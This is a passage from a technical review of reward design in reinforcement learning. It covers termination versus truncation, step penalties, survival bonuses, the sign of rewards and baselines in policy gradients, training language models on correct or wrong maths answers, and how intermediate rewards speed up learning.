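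The shrinking reward may not remove the incentive completely. If the reward falls linearly, the undiscounted total for an episode still grows until the episode reaches half the maximum length.

### How the learner treats an ending

The end of an episode can change behaviour even if the designer adds no constant reward or penalty. If an actor-critic method treats the end as a termination, it sets the future value to zero, so the critic's target is just the last reward, r. If it treats the end as a truncation, meaning the episode was interrupted but could have continued, the target is r + γV(s′). Termination makes the agent lose the rewards it could still have earned when rewards are mostly positive, but lets it avoid further losses when they are mostly negative.

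*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The method fine-tunes an existing policy while an expert watches and can press an emergency stop. In one test, the researchers set the added reward for interventions to zero and treated each stop as a termination. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, but it drifted from the original policy and its success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore treat the stop as a truncation, which penalises an intervention without also removing all future reward.

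Time limits raise the same issue. Reda and colleagues found that treating them as truncations significantly improved results, especially for a simulated ant and cheetah, which often reach the limit.

### Early stopping in policy search

Random search and evolutionary methods have no critic to estimate the rewards that would have followed if an episode had continued, so if all rewards are negative, a candidate whose episode ends early can look better than it is.

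Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, studied a controller that has to keep a pendulum upright. It applies a torque of θ times the pendulum's angle from upright. Because θ is the only parameter, they could plot the average cost of every possible policy. The cost at each step grows with the angle and the torque. The best value of θ is about −0.1, but there is also a false optimum near 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the controller reduces the cost by applying little torque.

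Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees). With costs, this created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over to stop the costs. With a survival bonus or non-negative rewards, the same rule removed the false optima. They suggest early termination with non-negative rewards as a default, because the designer then doesn't have to tune a bonus.

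The same problem arises if the search itself stops weak candidates to save time. In *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023) proposed a rule that stops a candidate when its running total falls far enough behind the best so far. A grace period gives each candidate some time to improve. They work through a pendulum task in which the reward at each step lies between −16.27 and 0.

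Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the grace period is five. A good policy that averages −5 per step ends with −500. A policy that applies no torque gets −16.27 per step, but the early-stopping rule ends its episode by the tenth step, so its total is no worse than −163. The useless policy's total penalty is less than a third of the good policy's, so the search may favour policies that fail as quickly as possible.

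Arza and colleagues describe two fixes. The first accepts a candidate as the best only if it has run for the full episode. This prevents a candidate that stopped early from being reported as the best, but misleading scores still guide the search. The second adds 16.28 to the reward at every step, which makes every reward positive. In the example, the good policy would then score 1,128 and the useless one about 0.1.

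They used only the first repair in their experiments, because they wanted a method that works without changing the reward. The experiments therefore did not test the added constant, though it is a sound repair in theory. The misleading scores did little visible harm. Over 30 repetitions of the pendulum task, the search reached a score of −10 in a median of under 150 seconds with early stopping, compared with over 300 seconds without it.

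A stopping rule can also change the task itself. In another test by Arza and colleagues, virtual creatures had to travel as far as possible, and an existing rule stopped any creature that fell behind a minimum speed. The researchers point out that this turned the task into travelling as fast as possible. The rule let the search evaluate 10 to 100 times as many candidates in the same time, but it also stopped any slow creature that would eventually have gone far.

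### When a step penalty is the right choice

A step penalty suits tasks in which the agent should finish quickly and can end the episode only by succeeding. The undiscounted return is then minus the time taken, so maximising it means finishing as quickly as possible.

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned reward functions from comparisons between pairs of simulated flights, using a preset reward function instead of a human judge. Such comparisons show which flight is better but don't set the zero point of the reward scale, so the researchers had to choose it. They made all rewards negative for a landing task because the end of an episode usually meant success. For two tasks of fixed length, they made all rewards positive and called the choice arbitrary.

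The most direct evidence on step penalties comes from robot arms. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used soft actor-critic to train a simulated arm to move its fingertip to a target. The task had three versions. The first gave a penalty equal to the distance from the target, and +1 inside it. The second gave +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. Both had episodes of 1,000 steps. The third gave −1 at every step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped moving.

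Over 30 runs per version, the agents with the step penalty learned more slowly and their results varied more during training, but their final policies were better. They reached the target about three times as fast with a large target and twice as fast with a small one, and they stayed on it longer. On the small target, they also scored higher on the distance-based reward than the agents trained with that reward. The step penalty may not account for the whole gain, because the versions also differed in when episodes ended, and only the third version required the arm to slow down.

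Vasan and colleagues made sure that the agent couldn't escape the per-step penalty by running out of time. When time ran out, the arm moved to a new starting position, but the episode continued and the agent received an extra penalty for the reset. For example, with a reward of −1 per step and a penalty of 20 per reset, an agent that runs out of time three times, after 100 steps each, and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385.

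The step penalty also works only if the untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues considered ten successes in 20,000 steps enough. They used this threshold to choose time limits for four real robots, which learned to reach targets from camera images within two to three hours.

An agent whose only reward is a constant penalty at every step learns to minimise the time to the goal. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such an agent has no incentive to slow down or stay there. The paper therefore counts the goal as reached only after the agent has matched several goal states in a row. Vasan and colleagues' condition on the arm's speed serves a similar purpose.

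Discounting can make an agent prefer faster success even without a penalty at each step. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for success at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise. If all episodes have the same length, discounting doesn't change how policies rank, and the best policy is the one most likely to succeed. If success ends the episode early, succeeding after T steps gives a return of γᵀ, so faster successes count for more. With γ = 0.99, a route that takes five steps and works 90% of the time has an expected return of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for a route that takes 20 steps and always works. An agent that should put reliability before speed needs γ = 1.

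The same conflict arises with step penalties. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied robots that must avoid traps such as staircases and steep slopes, where reaching the goal matters more than speed. One solution is to rule out unsafe behaviour before comparing times. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) proves that, under its reward design, the fastest policy that satisfies all constraints has the highest return.

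### Exploration from zero estimates

Step penalties can also make a value-based agent explore systematically. Suppose a Q-learner starts with estimates of zero and receives −1 for every move. All returns are negative, so zero is too optimistic for any action. In cell 2 of the five-cell column, the agent might first try moving up, which lowers the estimate for that action below zero. On its next visit, it tries moving down because that estimate is still zero. It keeps turning to actions it has tried less often. With a goal reward alone, the agent wanders at random until it first reaches the goal.

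Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalising each action or changing the starting estimates is enough to avoid the exponentially long search that a Q-learner may otherwise face. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, report that with the step penalty, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

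Sowerby and colleagues also found that an agent with a step penalty learned faster than one with a goal reward on a chain of 60 states, with the goal at one end and γ = 0.95. Exploring this chain is fairly easy, since a random walk crosses it in about 3,500 moves on average. Random exploration can take far longer in environments where one wrong move undoes a lot of progress.

The advantage comes from the starting estimates. In the chain, a penalty of −1 for every move except the last gives a return of

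−20 + 20γᵀ⁻¹

for an episode of T moves, while a goal reward of 1 gives γᵀ⁻¹. The first is 20 times the second minus a constant, so both rank all policies the same way. Multiplying every reward by 20 doesn't change the choices of a Q-learner that starts from zero and picks the highest estimate. The difference is that zero is the best imaginable return under the penalty and the worst under the goal reward. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a Q-learner with the goal reward and starting estimates of 1 would explore in the same way as the penalised one.

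A survival bonus instead makes starting estimates of zero too low, so the learner tends to stick with the first action it tried. Koenig and Simmons's result does not cover policy gradient methods, which don't choose actions by picking the highest estimated value.

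## How do positive and negative rewards change a policy update?

Without a baseline, a policy-gradient method makes an action more likely after any positive return and less likely after any negative one, even if every alternative would have been worse. The sign of the reward therefore affects learning even in a one-step task, where adding the same bonus or penalty to every reward cannot change the episode length or the best policy.

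### Opposite signs, same average

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions and the episode ends. The policy gives each action a score, or logit, and the softmax function makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Both logits start at 0, so both actions have a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the better action's logit is 0.5 if the agent samples that action and −0.5 if it samples the other. Multiplying by the reward minus the baseline gives these updates to the better action's logit, before the step size:

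| Reward for the worse and better action | Baseline | Update after the worse action | Update after the better action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +2 | 0 | −0.50 | +1.00 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| +1 and +2 | 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −2 and −1 | −1.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Sampling an action makes it more probable when rewards are positive, even if it is the worse action, and less probable when rewards are negative, even if it is the better one. The update has the same average and variance in both cases, and subtracting a baseline equal to the mean reward removes the variance.

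With a step size of 1, the first update moves the better action's probability to either 0.88 or 0.27, with equal chances, whether the rewards are positive or negative. The sign of the rewards makes a difference in the second update. If the probability has fallen to 0.27, the agent has a 73% chance of choosing the worse action next. When it does, positive rewards lower the better action's probability further, to 0.18, while negative rewards raise it to 0.52. Negative rewards therefore tend to correct an unlucky start, which positive rewards tend to compound. However, if the agent chooses the better action again, negative rewards lower that action's probability to 0.08.

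With more than two actions, a negative reward lowers the sampled action's logit and raises the logits of all the others, including those the agent has never tried. A positive reward does the reverse.

Subtracting 3 from every reward has the same effect on these updates as raising the baseline by 3, so research on baselines also applies to the sign of the reward. A critic eventually learns the shift and cancels it, but Bates and colleagues found that in some PPO software the critic's large early errors shrink the policy's updates.

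### Early commitment

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied how often an agent gets trapped by its first choices. They mostly used the natural policy gradient, which for a softmax policy divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so steps stay large even when one action dominates. In one test the two actions earned 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1 turned these into effective rewards of 2 and 1, as in the first row of the table. They ran the test 100 times at each of three step sizes. The agent settled on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

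Baselines are usually said to help by reducing variance, but they can also affect which action a policy settles on. To separate these effects, Chung and colleagues found the baseline with the lowest variance, then raised and lowered it by 0.5, which increases the variance equally. The task had three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent started with less than a 1% chance of choosing the best one. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became almost deterministic and some settled on the action worth 0.7, whereas all 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action.

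Some runs failed even with the minimum-variance baseline. This baseline can be below 0.7, the second-best action's reward, and sampling that action then makes it more probable. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has a higher variance, but it raises the best action's probability whichever action the agent samples.

They saw the same pattern in a longer task, a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 near the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Agents with a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance value got stuck on a policy that reached no goal before the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned higher returns but kept exploring and never fully settled on the best policy.

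*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung et al., 2023) shows that whether an agent commits permanently to one action depends on how fast its probability of trying any other action falls. If that probability is 1/t at step t, the chance of repeating the same action from step 2 to step T is 1/T. This goes to zero as T grows, so the agent eventually tries another action. If the probability is 1/t², the agent has a 50% chance of never trying another action from step 2 onward.

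With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural policy gradient makes the probability of the other actions fall exponentially while the agent repeats one action, so the agent can stay with a poor action forever. Subtracting the policy's current expected reward prevents this. As one action becomes more likely, the expected reward approaches that action's reward, so the advantage shrinks towards zero and the probabilities of the other actions fall no faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The variance of the gradient estimate is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance cannot be the reason it works. The policy can still take a long time to leave a poorer action. In a simulation with very noisy rewards, a policy that began with an 88% probability on an action with a mean reward of 0.95 needed about eight million updates to move to the action with a mean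 reward of 0.97.

The ordinary policy gradient is less likely to commit permanently to one action, because its update to the sampled action's logit contains the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as that action becomes more probable. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in one-step tasks where all actions have different average rewards, this method eventually finds the best action without a baseline and at any constant step size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies whose logits are linear functions of given features, under certain conditions on those features.

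However, eventual success can take longer than any practical training run. In a four-action test in *Small steps no more*, all ten runs succeeded with step sizes of 1 and 10. One run in ten was still stuck after a million steps with a step size of 100, as were three in ten with a step size of 1,000.

Subtracting a constant from every reward also makes value-based agents explore more, because their initial value estimates become optimistic. In a grid world in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), a negative shift sped up Q-learning enough to beat a standard exploration method based on visit counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports a similar result for an agent that adjusts the settings of a genetic algorithm. Every negative shift did better than the positive ones, which failed completely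 on problem sizes above 50.

### One large penalty in a batch

Many policy-gradient programs normalise each return by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. A single severe penalty can then obscure the other differences in return within the batch. Suppose nine episodes return 1 and a tenth ends in a crash and returns −100. The mean is −9.1 and the standard deviation is 30.3. After normalisation, each ordinary episode has an advantage of 0.33 and the crash has one of −3.

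Dividing by the standard deviation of 30.3 now reduces a difference of 1 between two ordinary episodes to 0.033. In a batch with five returns of 1 and five of 2, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the same difference becomes 2, about sixty times as large. From the batch with the crash, the agent learns to avoid crashing but learns very little about which ordinary episodes were better, and the update makes the actions in all of them more probable.

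Increasing the penalty to −1,000 leaves the advantages at 0.33 and −3, but a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.0033. Without the division, a difference of 1 would keep its size, but the crash would have a weight of −900.9 and dominate the update. (The variance that a penalty adds can also be useful, if all the rewards in a group would otherwise be equal.)

Policy search methods that rank their candidates avoid this problem. The cross-entropy method keeps only the best few per cent, so a poor candidate ranks last whether it scores −10 or −1,000, while a difference of 1 between the top two still decides which ranks first. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. Chung and colleagues see a parallel with their own results, in which whether an action's reward was above or below the baseline mattered more than the size of the difference.

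Ranking also discards information about how bad a failure was. But the size of the penalty still matters if the search runs each candidate several times and ranks them by average return. A candidate with nine returns of 1 and one of −100 averages −9.1 and ranks below a candidate that always returns 0. With a penalty of −5, the first candidate would average 0.4 and rank higher.

Some policy search methods, such as the random search of Mania and colleagues, use total rewards instead of ranks. This method subtracts one episode's total from another's, which cancels a constant added to both. But a crash in one of the two episodes still produces a large difference and increases the standard deviation that divides the whole update.

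### Learning from only correct or only wrong answers

Maths problems are a direct way to test positive and negative rewards in language models, because a program can check each final answer. The model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, and all the tokens in an answer receive the same reward.

Changing the reward numbers alone would have no effect under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), because rewards of 1 and 0 for correct and wrong answers give the same normalised advantages as rewards of 0 and −1. Researchers therefore have to leave out either the correct or the wrong answers, or change the weights after subtracting the baseline.

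Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from wrong answers, with a reward of −1. A third learned from both but gave correct answers a tenth as much weight as wrong ones.

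Their measure was pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 measures accuracy. Pass@256 also depends on diversity, because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer gains nothing from more attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
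| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, correct at one tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The model that never received a reward for a correct answer was almost as accurate on the first try as the models trained with GRPO and PPO, and it kept the original model's diversity. The model trained only on correct answers also improved on the first try, but on MATH it fell behind the original model when given four or more tries. The MATH results are the most reliable. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is a single problem.

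Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the way a softmax redistributes probability. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model samples the first, and the final answer is wrong. With a reward of −1, the logits change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1 times the step size, so the more probable of the other two tokens gains more. If the answer is correct and the reward is +1, the signs reverse and that token loses more, even if it would also have led to a correct answer.

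Two other features protect what the model already knows. If the sampled token had a probability near 1, as in routine grammar, the update is close to zero. And if the model trains only on wrong answers, a problem produces no more updates once the model stops making mistakes on it. Measurements during training fit this account. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, stayed near its original level when the model trained only on wrong answers but fell quickly when it trained only on correct ones.

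Training only on wrong answers depends on the model already giving good alternatives a reasonable probability. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. They trained one of them, Qwen3-4B, with its step-by-step thinking mode turned off. Training on wrong answers raised its first-try score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with thinking turned on, while training on correct answers did not improve the model. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates of wrong-only training, but not when training also gave correct answers a small weight.

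*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns much more from wrong answers that are near misses than from random errors, and proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Learning from an older model's answers

Zhu and colleagues trained each model on its own recent answers, which is on-policy learning. Large training systems often use answers from an older version of the model, because generating and checking new ones takes time. For this off-policy case, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, instead recommend giving more weight to successes than to failures. They reason that a model has less to learn from mistakes it might no longer make.

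Off-policy, the baseline changes the average update as well as the noise. The argument that a baseline cancels out requires the agent to sample actions with its current probabilities. Let μ(y) be the older policy's probability for action y, V_μ its expected reward, and V the baseline. If the method does not correct for the age of the data, the average update to the logit of y is

μ(y)(r(y) − V) − (V_μ − V)π(y)

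The second term slows the growth of an action's logit. When V is below V_μ, this effect strengthens as the action becomes more probable, and learning eventually stops. When V equals V_μ, the second term vanishes, and the logit with the largest first term grows faster than the others until its action has all the probability.

As an example, take three actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0, which the older policy chose with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Its expected reward is 0.5. Arnal and colleagues' formula gives these final policies:

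| Baseline | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0.8 | Action worth 0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

With a baseline of 0.5, the policy permanently stops choosing the best action because the older policy rarely tried it. With a baseline of 0, that action's probability doubles, and a second round with fresh data from the new policy would raise it to 0.24. With a very low baseline, however, each round changes the policy only slightly.

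High baselines therefore cause premature commitment in off-policy training, whereas low baselines cause it in on-policy training. The difference arises because, in on-policy training, an action that becomes more probable appears more often in the next sample and gets reinforced again. Off-policy training lacks this feedback because the sample stays the same until the next refresh.

Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, with rewards of 1 and −1. They replaced the older model with the current one every 250 updates. The baseline was the mean reward of the eight answers to each problem plus an adjustable offset. With an offset of zero, accuracy eventually collapsed in all seven runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Positive offsets made it collapse sooner. Negative offsets kept training stable, and those closer to zero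 generally gave higher accuracy. Arnal and colleagues suggest an offset of about −0.1.

An offset of 0.1 changes the advantages only slightly. With two correct answers in eight, the advantages become 1.6 and −0.4 instead of 1.5 and −0.5. If all eight answers are wrong, each has an advantage of +0.1 instead of 0, so the model learns to imitate them slightly. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the offset as an added term that makes the model imitate its older version, which keeps it from drifting too far.

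The evidence is more mixed for accuracy than for stability. Arnal and colleagues found that their method learned faster than GRPO on old data and ended with higher accuracy, but they call for more tests. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the method averaged 48.4% on seven maths tests, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but lower on AMC23 and both years of AIME. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also treats correct and wrong answers differently to keep training stable, but does so when it corrects for the difference between the older and current models.

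### How much weight should wrong answers have?

Even with fresh answers, the best balance varies from model to model. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming and software engineering, and also tested some on mathematics. To isolate the effect of sign, they started from the reward minus the group mean and divided the negative advantages by a number δ. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct answers push up with a total weight of 1.5, and the wrong ones push down with the same total. Setting δ to 0.5 doubles the downward total to 3.

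Putting more weight on correct answers made entropy collapse, while putting more on wrong answers raised it. Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with equal total weight on correct and wrong answers, then adding weight to wrong answers only if entropy collapses. They used a δ of 0.3 or 0.5 for their 7-billion-parameter model, so wrong answers counted two to three times as much as usual, and a δ of 0.8 for their 32-billion-parameter model. They argue that a small model's correct answers follow a few brittle patterns, so reinforcing them speeds up the collapse.

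They also qualify Zhu and colleagues' explanation. Under plain gradient descent, a token with a tiny probability gains almost no probability when the model lowers that of another token. But language-model training normally uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. If wrong answers have more total weight than correct ones, Adam can raise the probability of every token the model never samples, including nonsensical ones, by a similar amount. A moderate amount of this can revive a collapsed policy, but too much erases useful knowledge, which may be why Zhu and colleagues' model declined after long training on wrong answers alone.

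High entropy is also an unreliable sign of diversity. In Decugis and colleagues' runs, models with higher entropy tended to produce less varied output. Diversity depended more on which problems training weighted most. On a programming benchmark, pass@100 was highest when training focused on problems the model solved 25% to 40% of the time.

Their method, FADE, adjusts both weights during training. It strengthens the push against wrong answers when entropy falls below a target, and it shifts emphasis between harder and easier problems as the model improves. On the same benchmark, it beat the best fixed weights at every number of tries, though some of the gain may come from the choice of problems rather than the balance between correct and wrong answers.

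## When do intermediate rewards speed up learning?

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task must first reach that reward by chance, then work out which of its actions led to it. Intermediate rewards can help with both problems. How much they help depends on how far away the first useful feedback would be without them.

### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, called this distance the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent makes before it gets accurate feedback. More exactly, a task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state the best policy visits, the agent can identify the best first action by comparing the rewards of all H-step plans. The average returns of those plans must also differ enough, relative to their noise, for the agent to tell them apart in a reasonable number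 of trials. The horizon is 1 if the reward for a single move shows whether the move was right, and it is the length of the task if all the information comes at the end.

Suppose a corridor has ten pairs of doors in a row. At each pair the agent picks one door, and the wrong door ends the episode. The agent guesses until it earns a reward, then repeats the choices that earned that reward. The table shows the average number of episodes it needs to get through the corridor for the first time.

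| Reward for passing | Reward horizon | 10 pairs of doors | 20 pairs of doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last pair only | 10 or 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Every fifth pair | 5 | 63 | 125 |
| Every pair | 1 | 11 | 21 |

Doubling the length of the corridor squares the number of episodes needed to learn the task if the only reward is at the end, but about doubles it if there are regular rewards along the way.

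Laud and DeJong proved a similar result for an algorithm that tries every plan of length H from each state it needs to learn. Its learning time grows exponentially with H and depends on the number of states a good policy is likely to visit, not the total number of states.

They also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. Averaged over ten runs, the walker first covered 11 metres after 1,400 episodes when it received a shaping reward after every action, 2,700 when it received one every 5 actions, 4,500 when it received one every 15 actions, and 7,000 when it received none.

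Frequent shaping therefore made learning five times as fast, which is a large gain but far from exponential. With two actions, there are 16,384 times as many plans of length 15 as of length 1, but Q-learning doesn't try every plan, because it passes value estimates back from each state to the one before. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of delay. Each delayed reward was the average over its interval, not the sum, so the walkers that waited longer received less shaping reward in total.

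### Late rewards and rare rewards

In the corridor, each extra pair of doors makes the reward both later and less likely. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated the two effects in a model they could solve mathematically. The agent learns with REINFORCE. It chooses a series of velocities that carry it to an end point, and its reward depends mostly on how close that point is to a target. A smaller or more distant target makes the reward rarer, and dividing the journey into more steps means the agent makes more decisions before the reward arrives.

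The rarity of rewards slowed learning far more than their delay did. Learning time grew exponentially with the square of the starting distance and with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of steps. By the paper's formula, moving the starting point from two target widths away to four multiplies the learning time by about 46, where the width includes the spread from the agent's exploration. Delay only added a second phase, in which an agent that could already hit the target learned to take a straighter route.

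This suggests that shaping helps mainly by making informative rewards less rare. However, the model follows the average update, so it leaves out the noise that long episodes add to REINFORCE. It also keeps total exploration the same regardless of the number of steps, whereas in a task like the corridor, where one wrong step ruins the attempt, more steps make success rarer.

### Ruling out parts of the task

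A good hint can also save the agent from exploring places that don't matter. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved this for a value-based algorithm that explores systematically. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return available from each state. The estimate can be wrong, but there has to be a factor β of at least 1 such that

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

in every state, where V*(s) is the true best return. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and states that can each occur at only one point in an episode.

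The algorithm uses the designer's estimate Ṽ to scale a temporary bonus for rarely tried actions, instead of adding Ṽ itself to the reward. It also caps its own value estimate for each state at βṼ(s). Suppose the best return from a junction is 10 and the designer's estimate for the left branch is 4. With β = 1.5, the algorithm can value the left branch at no more than 6, so it soon stops going left and never explores the states beyond. With β = 3, the cap is 12 and the algorithm can't rule the branch out. Because β must be large enough to make up for the worst underestimate anywhere in the task, one very poor estimate can weaken the guidance from Ṽ in every state.

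The theorem limits the regret, which is the total return the agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. The main term of the limit grows with the square root of

remaining states × actions × episodes

where the remaining states are those that the estimate can't rule out. Ruling out half of the states cuts this term by about 29%, and ruling out 99% cuts it by a factor of ten. The cost of discovering which branches to avoid grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

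Results in simulated mazes fit the theory. The hint sped up learning a lot in a corridor where the agent started in the middle, because it ruled out the half without the goal. It helped much less in a corridor where all exploration led in the same direction. Capping the value estimates usually helped more than scaling the bonus, and a very large β slowed learning.

The theorem shows that a hint saves time only if it is accurate enough to separate the useful branches from the useless ones. The theorem doesn't cover policy gradients or ordinary shaping rewards.

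### A solvable model of policy learning

*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a model closer to policy gradients. In each episode, the agent makes T decisions. For each one, it sees a list x of D random numbers and answers +1 or −1. Its policy is a list of weights w, and its answer y is the sign of the weighted sum w·x. A second, hidden list of weights determines the right answers.

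The agent never sees the right answers. At the end of the episode it receives a reward r₁ if all T answers were right and a penalty −r₂ otherwise. Calling this number G, the update is

w ← w + η/(T√D) · G · Σ yₜxₜ

This is a simplified form of REINFORCE, and simulations with REINFORCE itself gave similar results.

Let ρ be the alignment between the agent's weights and the hidden ones, from 0 for a random policy to 1 for a perfect one. The probability of a single right answer is

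P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

and the probability of earning the reward is Pᵀ. With T = 12, an untrained agent has P = 0.5 and succeeds in one episode in 4,096. Each further decision halves its chances, so the initial plateau, during which the agent barely improves, gets longer as T grows. Once P reaches 0.6, the agent succeeds in one episode in 459, and at 0.9 it succeeds in 28% of episodes. Progress therefore speeds up suddenly after a long wait.

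Partial rewards shorten the plateau because the agent can earn them sooner. In one version, Patel and colleagues added a reward of 0.2 for getting an initial stretch of answers right. If that stretch is six answers long, an untrained agent earns the reward in one of every 64 episodes. In another, the agent earned a small reward for each right answer, and an untrained agent answers correctly half the time.

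A failure penalty shortens the plateau in a different way, by letting the agent learn from episodes that would otherwise produce no update. But it also adds noise. If the length of w stays fixed at 1 per dimension and r₁ and r₂ include the step size, the model's equations simplify to

dρ/dα = (r₁ + r₂)(1 − ρ²)Pᵀ⁻¹/√(2π) − (ρ/2T)[r₁²Pᵀ + r₂²(1 − Pᵀ)]

where α is training time. The first term is what the agent learns, and the second is the alignment it loses to noise in the updates. The penalty adds to the first term in proportion to r₂ but to the second in proportion to r₂². A small penalty therefore helps, while a large one can stop learning altogether. With T = 13 and r₁ = r₂ = 1, the alignment settles at about 0.005, barely better than guessing. With a penalty of 0.1 instead, this trap disappears. A smaller step size can also remove it, because it weakens the noise more than the learning,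 but training then takes longer.

Patel and colleagues found a range of penalties, between harmless ones and those that make learning fail, where training can settle at either a good policy or a bad one. From a random start, it almost always settles at the bad one. As the penalty increases toward this range, training slows down overall, even though it starts faster. Only small penalties shortened training as a whole, and only slightly. In simulations of the model that didn't fix the length of the weight vector, some agents escaped from the bad policy by chance, so results varied widely between runs.

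Patel and colleagues also tried an easier rule, which rewarded agents for getting at least n of 13 answers right. Lower values of n led to faster learning at first but a less accurate final policy. An untrained agent gets at least 10 answers right in 4.6% of episodes but all 13 in only 0.01%. However, with n = 10, a rewarded episode can contain up to three wrong answers, which the update reinforces along with the right ones. A good agent also has little more reward to gain by improving under this rule. With P = 0.95, it already earns the reward in 99.7% of episodes, compared with 51% when all 13 answers must be right.

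The same trade-off appeared in a modified version of the game Bossfight, where the agent had to dodge projectiles for 100 steps to earn a reward. Agents trained with four lives learned faster than agents trained with one, but the one-life agents eventually did better when tested with one life. In Pong, agents that had to survive longer to earn the reward also learned more slowly. Those with targets of 50 and 70 steps began to catch up with the agents on shorter targets, but training ended before their final performance was clear.

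The agent's answers in this model don't affect what it sees next, so the model omits an important part of reinforcement learning. It can explain why a rare reward slows learning, but not how an agent navigates an unfamiliar environment.

### Rewards that the agent can reach early

In experiments, added rewards speed up learning when the agent can earn them early in training, they reward progress on the task, and they don't outweigh the task's own reward.

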